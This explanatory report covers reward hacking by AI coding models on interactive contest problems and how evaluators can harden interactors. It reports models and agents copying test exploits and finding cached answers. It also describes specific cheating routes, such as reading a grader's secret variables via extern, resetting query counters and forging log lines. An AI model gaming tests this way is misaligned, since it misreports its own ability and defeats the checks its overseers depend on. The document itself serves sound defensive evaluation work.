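Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested more recent models on contest problems from CodeContests. They trained small models that learned to make the testing software report a pass for wrong programs. They then showed other models some of these programs, written for different problems, as examples. A program counted as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

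The table shows the percentage of the models' own programs that were exploits after they had seen five examples. The examples in each column came from a different small model, and each small model relied mainly on a different trick.

| Model | Examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Examples from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
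| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The rates were near zero when the examples came from small models partway through the training. The figures therefore show how readily a model copies an exploit from someone else's code rather than how often it would invent one. The large differences between capable models suggest that greater ability does not inevitably lead a model to exploit tests. o3-mini-high's program would not count under Hu and colleagues' definition, because it would not have passed any test.

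No published test appears to measure how often agents try to exploit the interactor on interactive contest problems. InteractBench and LiveCodeBench Pro evaluate programs that a model writes in one go, while *EvilGenie* and the study by Hu and colleagues use problems with stored tests. Developers have run agents on FrontierCS, which has many interactive problems, but an average score doesn't show how an agent earned its points.

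Results for agents could differ in either direction. An agent that can run its program against an interactor would quickly discover that the hidden expression never arrives, and might write a proper solver. But an agent with access to files could look for the hidden data outside the exchange, which a solver limited to standard input and output can't do.

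## How can an interactor be made hard to cheat?

The program that o3-mini-high wrote to copy the hidden expression could not succeed because it never received the expression. An evaluator has to keep the answer hidden from solvers, and also stop them from exceeding the query budget unnoticed or passing by luck.

### Separate processes

Li and colleagues' harness runs the solver and the interactor as two processes, each in a sandbox with its own time and memory limits. The processes exchange only text. The solver can't read the interactor's variables, so its only information about the hidden data comes from the replies.

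In a grader-linked task, the solver and the grader may run as one program and share memory. Suppose the grader stores the hidden array in a global variable called `secret` and counts queries in another called `calls`. A C++ solver could include these lines:

```
extern int secret[];
extern int calls;
```

A solver could use `extern` to access variables defined elsewhere in the program, which would let it read the whole array or reset the query count to zero. Resetting the count would raise the solver's score in a task such as IOI's *Combo*, where it looks for a hidden string of letters and is scored on how many times it calls `press`.

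Judges can make such tricks harder by keeping the real grader's code secret. For one task of this form, the online judge Public Judge supplies a sample interactor and warns that the final one will be different. A solver then can't rely on variable names, but it may still share memory with the hidden data. A safer design keeps the function call but moves both the data and the counter to another process, so the function compiled with the solver only forwards each query and returns the reply.

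A solver and an interactor that run as separate processes can still share a disk. Li and colleagues' interactors read the hidden case from one file and write the query count to a separate log file, so the harness has to block the solver's access to both. The harness uses the last count in the log, so a solver that could append the line `queries=3` would hide an overrun.

### Agents with access to files

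An agent may spend hours writing and testing a solver before the harness runs it, so the hidden cases and the interactor must be kept where neither the agent nor the solver can access them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that agents on a contract-review suite found cached answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox.

An InteractBench task package contains the hidden cases and the interactor, and may also contain the generator. Keeping these together is convenient for grading finished programs, but a developer shouldn't give an agent the whole package. Even without the cases, an agent that had the generator and the seeds could recreate every test.

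The developer could instead let the agent test its programs against an interactor on another machine. The agent would see only the replies, but it could still combine what it learned from several runs. Suppose the hidden number is between 1 and 1,000,000 and the limit is 10 queries. Ten yes-or-no replies separate at most 1,024 cases, so no solver can reliably find the number in one run. With two runs on the same number, the agent can complete a binary search and write the result into its final program. The developer can prevent this by using new hidden data for every run.

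### What happens after query 150?

The published interactor for the stolen books problem answers the first 150 queries in a test case truthfully. It replies −1 to any further query but doesn't end the run, so the solver can still name three books. If they are the right ones, the interactor reports success and logs the number of queries and the limit, for example 151 and 150. The harness then compares the two numbers and rejects the solver. Anyone who used the interactor without this comparison would accept the solver.

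An interactor can handle excess queries in three ways:

| Response to an excess query | Advantage | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | The solver gets no further information and can't submit an answer | The log doesn't show how many queries the method needed |
| Reply −1 and continue | The solver gets no further information about the hidden data | The solver can still answer, so the harness must check the count |
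| Reply truthfully and record the count | The log shows how far the method exceeds the limit | The solver gains information, and a lost or altered log could let it pass |

Li and colleagues instruct the models writing interactors to count queries and leave enforcement to the harness. To stop endless runs, they recommend a hard cap of 200,000 queries or ten times the query limit, whichever is larger. In the video-game problem, DeepSeek-V3.2's final count of 2^20 suggested that its program was trying every sequence of turns. The log would not have contained this clue if the interactor had ended the run at the query limit.

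If an evaluator records excess queries, the log has to survive a failed run. The harness may kill a stalled interactor before it can write its final query count, so Li and colleagues require the interactor to log the count and the limit before it first waits for the solver and again whenever it exits. The harness should also treat a missing count as an error, not as zero.

The total query count can hide an overrun in a single test case. Codeforces' *Library of Magic* (2024), the stolen books problem, allows up to 300 test cases in one run, and the interactor logs a limit of 150 queries times the number of cases. With two cases, a solver could send 151 queries in one and 100 in the other and still be under the total limit of 300 queries. The solver would gain nothing from the extra query, because the reply is −1. The published generator puts only one case in each run, so the total can't hide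 an overrun there.

Answers need a limit as well. They don't count as queries, so a solver with unlimited answers could rule out possibilities by guessing, without using up its queries. The stolen books interactor prevents this by ending the run at the first wrong answer.

### How far can guessing get?

In the problem of finding a number up to a million, a solver that stops after 19 queries can be right for at most 524,288 of the numbers. If the judges choose one number at random and fix it, the solver passes with a probability of up to 52%. If they choose 100 numbers independently and require a correct answer for all of them, its chance is at most

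```
0.524288^100 ≈ 9 × 10^−29
```

A hundred tests work much less well against a solver that is nearly always right:

| Chance of passing one case | Chance of passing 100 independent cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a model writes five programs that each have an independent 37% chance of passing, at least one passes about 90% of the time.

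The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A hundred copies of the same case would test a deterministic solver no better than one copy.

An interactor can reject lucky guesses even when the hidden data are fixed. In the applicant-ranking task described earlier, the solver's comparisons must prove that its group of the K strongest applicants is the only possible one. Suppose there are three applicants, K is 1, and the solver has learned only that applicant 1 beats applicant 2. If it names applicant 1, it may be right, but applicant 3 could be stronger. The interactor can detect such a guess by checking whether the comparisons, directly or through a chain, place every chosen applicant above every applicant not chosen.

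### An interactor that discards the most useful reply

Codeforces problem 2096G uses an adaptive interactor to rule out lucky guesses. The hidden number is between 1 and n. The solver announces the number of queries and sends them all at once. Each query is a list containing an even number of different values. The reply is L if the hidden number is in the first half of the list, R if it is in the second half, and N if it isn't in the list. The solver receives all the replies together, with one replaced by a question mark.

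As explained earlier, q must satisfy 3^(q−1) ≥ n. For n = 200,000, the smallest q is 13, because 3^11 = 177,147 is too small and 3^12 = 531,441 is large enough.

This many queries is also enough. The solver can give each number its own code of q replies, counting L as 1, R as −1 and N as 0, and use only codes whose sum is a multiple of 3. The first q − 1 entries can be anything and they determine the last, so there are 3^(q−1) codes. If any one entry is missing, the others determine it. Each list also needs as many Ls as Rs, so the solver can use codes in pairs that swap L and R, and add the code with only Ns if n is odd. Including one pair without any Ns keeps every list from being empty.

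For n = 4 the minimum is three queries. The table shows the replies to two sets of queries. The flawed set is "1 2 3 4", "1 3 2 4" and then "1 2 3 4" again. The sound set is "1 3 2 4", "1 4 2 3" and "1 2".

| Hidden number | Replies, flawed set | Replies, sound set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L L L | L L L |
| 2 | L R L | R R R |
| 3 | R L R | L R N |
| 4 | R R R | R L N |

Li and colleagues' interactor tries discarding each reply in turn and groups the numbers that the remaining replies don't distinguish. With the flawed set, discarding the first or the third reply still leaves all four numbers distinct. Discarding the second puts 1 and 2 in one group, and 3 and 4 in another. The interactor picks the largest group, breaking ties by the earliest discarded reply and then by the smallest number in the group. It therefore sends "L ? L" and rejects both 1 and 2 as answers, because the replies don't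 determine which is right.

An interactor that chose the hidden number and the discarded reply at random would accept the flawed solver five times in six, if the solver guessed when it was unsure. The adaptive interactor always rejects it. For n = 200,000, one run of the adaptive interactor checks the solver's queries against all 2.6 million combinations of hidden number and discarded reply.

A solver could still cheat the printed code by sending sound queries and printing 1 without looking at the replies. It would pass every test. With a sound set of queries, every group contains just one number, so all the choices are tied, and the rule for ties always discards the first reply and selects the number 1.

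This shortcut saves a solver little work, because designing the queries is the harder part of the problem. But the interactor also can't detect a solver that decodes the replies wrongly for other numbers or when a different reply is missing. Li and colleagues used a fixed rule for ties to make the results repeatable. Choosing randomly among the tied options, with a recorded seed, would be just as repeatable and would remove this weakness.

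### When the hidden data must stay fixed

An evaluator can't make every interactor adaptive, because some problems are solvable only if the hidden data are fixed in advance. Suppose exactly half of 1,000 boxes contain a prize, and the solver has 20 queries to find one. A solver that opens boxes at random fails less than once in a million attempts. But because 500 boxes are empty, an adaptive interactor could call all 20 opened boxes empty, and every solver would fail.

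The problem statement should therefore specify whether the interactor can adapt, as it does in InteractBench. The statement for *Combo* specifies that the grader is not adaptive and that the string is fixed from the start. *Prize*, from the IOI, and a number-guessing task from a Bulgarian contest published by Infos (2025) both allow adaptive behaviour in some test cases.

Adaptive interactors also take more work. After each query, the interactor has to choose a reply that fits all the earlier ones and helps the solver as little as possible. In problem 2096G, it can do this by sorting 200,000 codes 13 times. An adaptive version of the stolen books problem would start with about 1.7 × 10^53 possible sets of books, too many to list, so its author would need another method.

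An adaptive interactor also makes tests harder to repeat. Unlike a test with fixed data, it may end up with different hidden data for each solver given the same test file, and even for two runs of a solver that makes random choices. To reproduce a failure, researchers need the transcript as well as the test file.

### New seeds and held-out tests

If hidden cases become public, a model may learn them in training or an agent may find them online. With a seeded generator, an evaluator can easily make new cases without changing the interactor.

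How much new seeds change the test cases depends on the generator. In the stolen books generator, seeds 1 to 3 produce the hand-made cases. If an evaluator replaced the old seeds with 101 to 200 and kept the default settings, the tests would lose the smallest library, with n = 3, and about half the new cases would again have 1, 2^59 − 1 and 2^59 as the stolen books. It would be better to keep the hand-made cases, vary n much more, and leave some cases unpublished.

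In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests from the agent, up to ten tests. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were exploits, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every hidden test. Hidden tests can therefore expose copied answers, but they don't reliably separate cheating from ordinary mistakes.

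### Can a model recognise an exploit?

Reading the code can reveal an attempted exploit even when the program fails. Gabor and colleagues gave seven models the problem statement and the code, and asked them to judge whether each program was an exploit, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt. They compared these judgements with human review for 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code. On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. GPT-5 made one mistake, taking an adjustable parameter in a legitimate program as a sign of a heuristic.

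The results are good evidence that the model judges, which Gabor and colleagues call highly effective, raise few false alarms, but weaker evidence that they catch most exploits. Only four of the runs on unambiguous problems were clear exploits, and a judge that caught half of all exploits would catch all four about 6% of the time. Human reviewers also checked only the flagged runs and a sample of the others, so they could have missed exploits that no detector flagged.

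Across all problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of runs and missed about one exploit in six. Gabor and colleagues cite a similar test on more complex tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The miss rate in that test was the same, but the false-alarm rate was 4.6%.

These rates determine how many programs people would have to check. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of InteractBench's 322 problems and 1% of the 3,220 programs are exploits. A judge with GPT-5's error rates would find about 27 of the 32 exploits and also flag about 32 honest programs. With METR's false-alarm rate, it would flag about 147 honest programs. A person could check either list, but the benchmark shouldn't reject programs based only on the judge's verdict.

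The judge's prompt would also need to change for interactive problems. Gabor and colleagues ask the judge whether a program reads test files or contains expected outputs. o3-mini-high's program does neither, because it looks for the answer in its ordinary input. The prompt should also cover programs that try to read anything the protocol doesn't provide.

A simpler check is to look in the query log for query counts that are too low. Three yes-or-no replies can distinguish only eight cases, so a solver that finds a number up to a million in three queries on all 100 tests must have another source of information. A low count isn't always suspicious, though. GPT-5.2's program for the stolen books problem sends no queries when n = 3, because the stolen books can only be 1, 2 and 3.

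Wahi recommends planting "canary" cases that no honest program can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The counting bound can be used to design one for an interactive problem. If the solver has only five queries to find a random number up to a million, its chance of success is at most 32 in a million. Wahi concedes that a careful exploit could be written to fail the canary. Canaries might also provoke cheating, since the agents in *EvilGenie* exploited the tests far more often when an honest solution was likely to fail.
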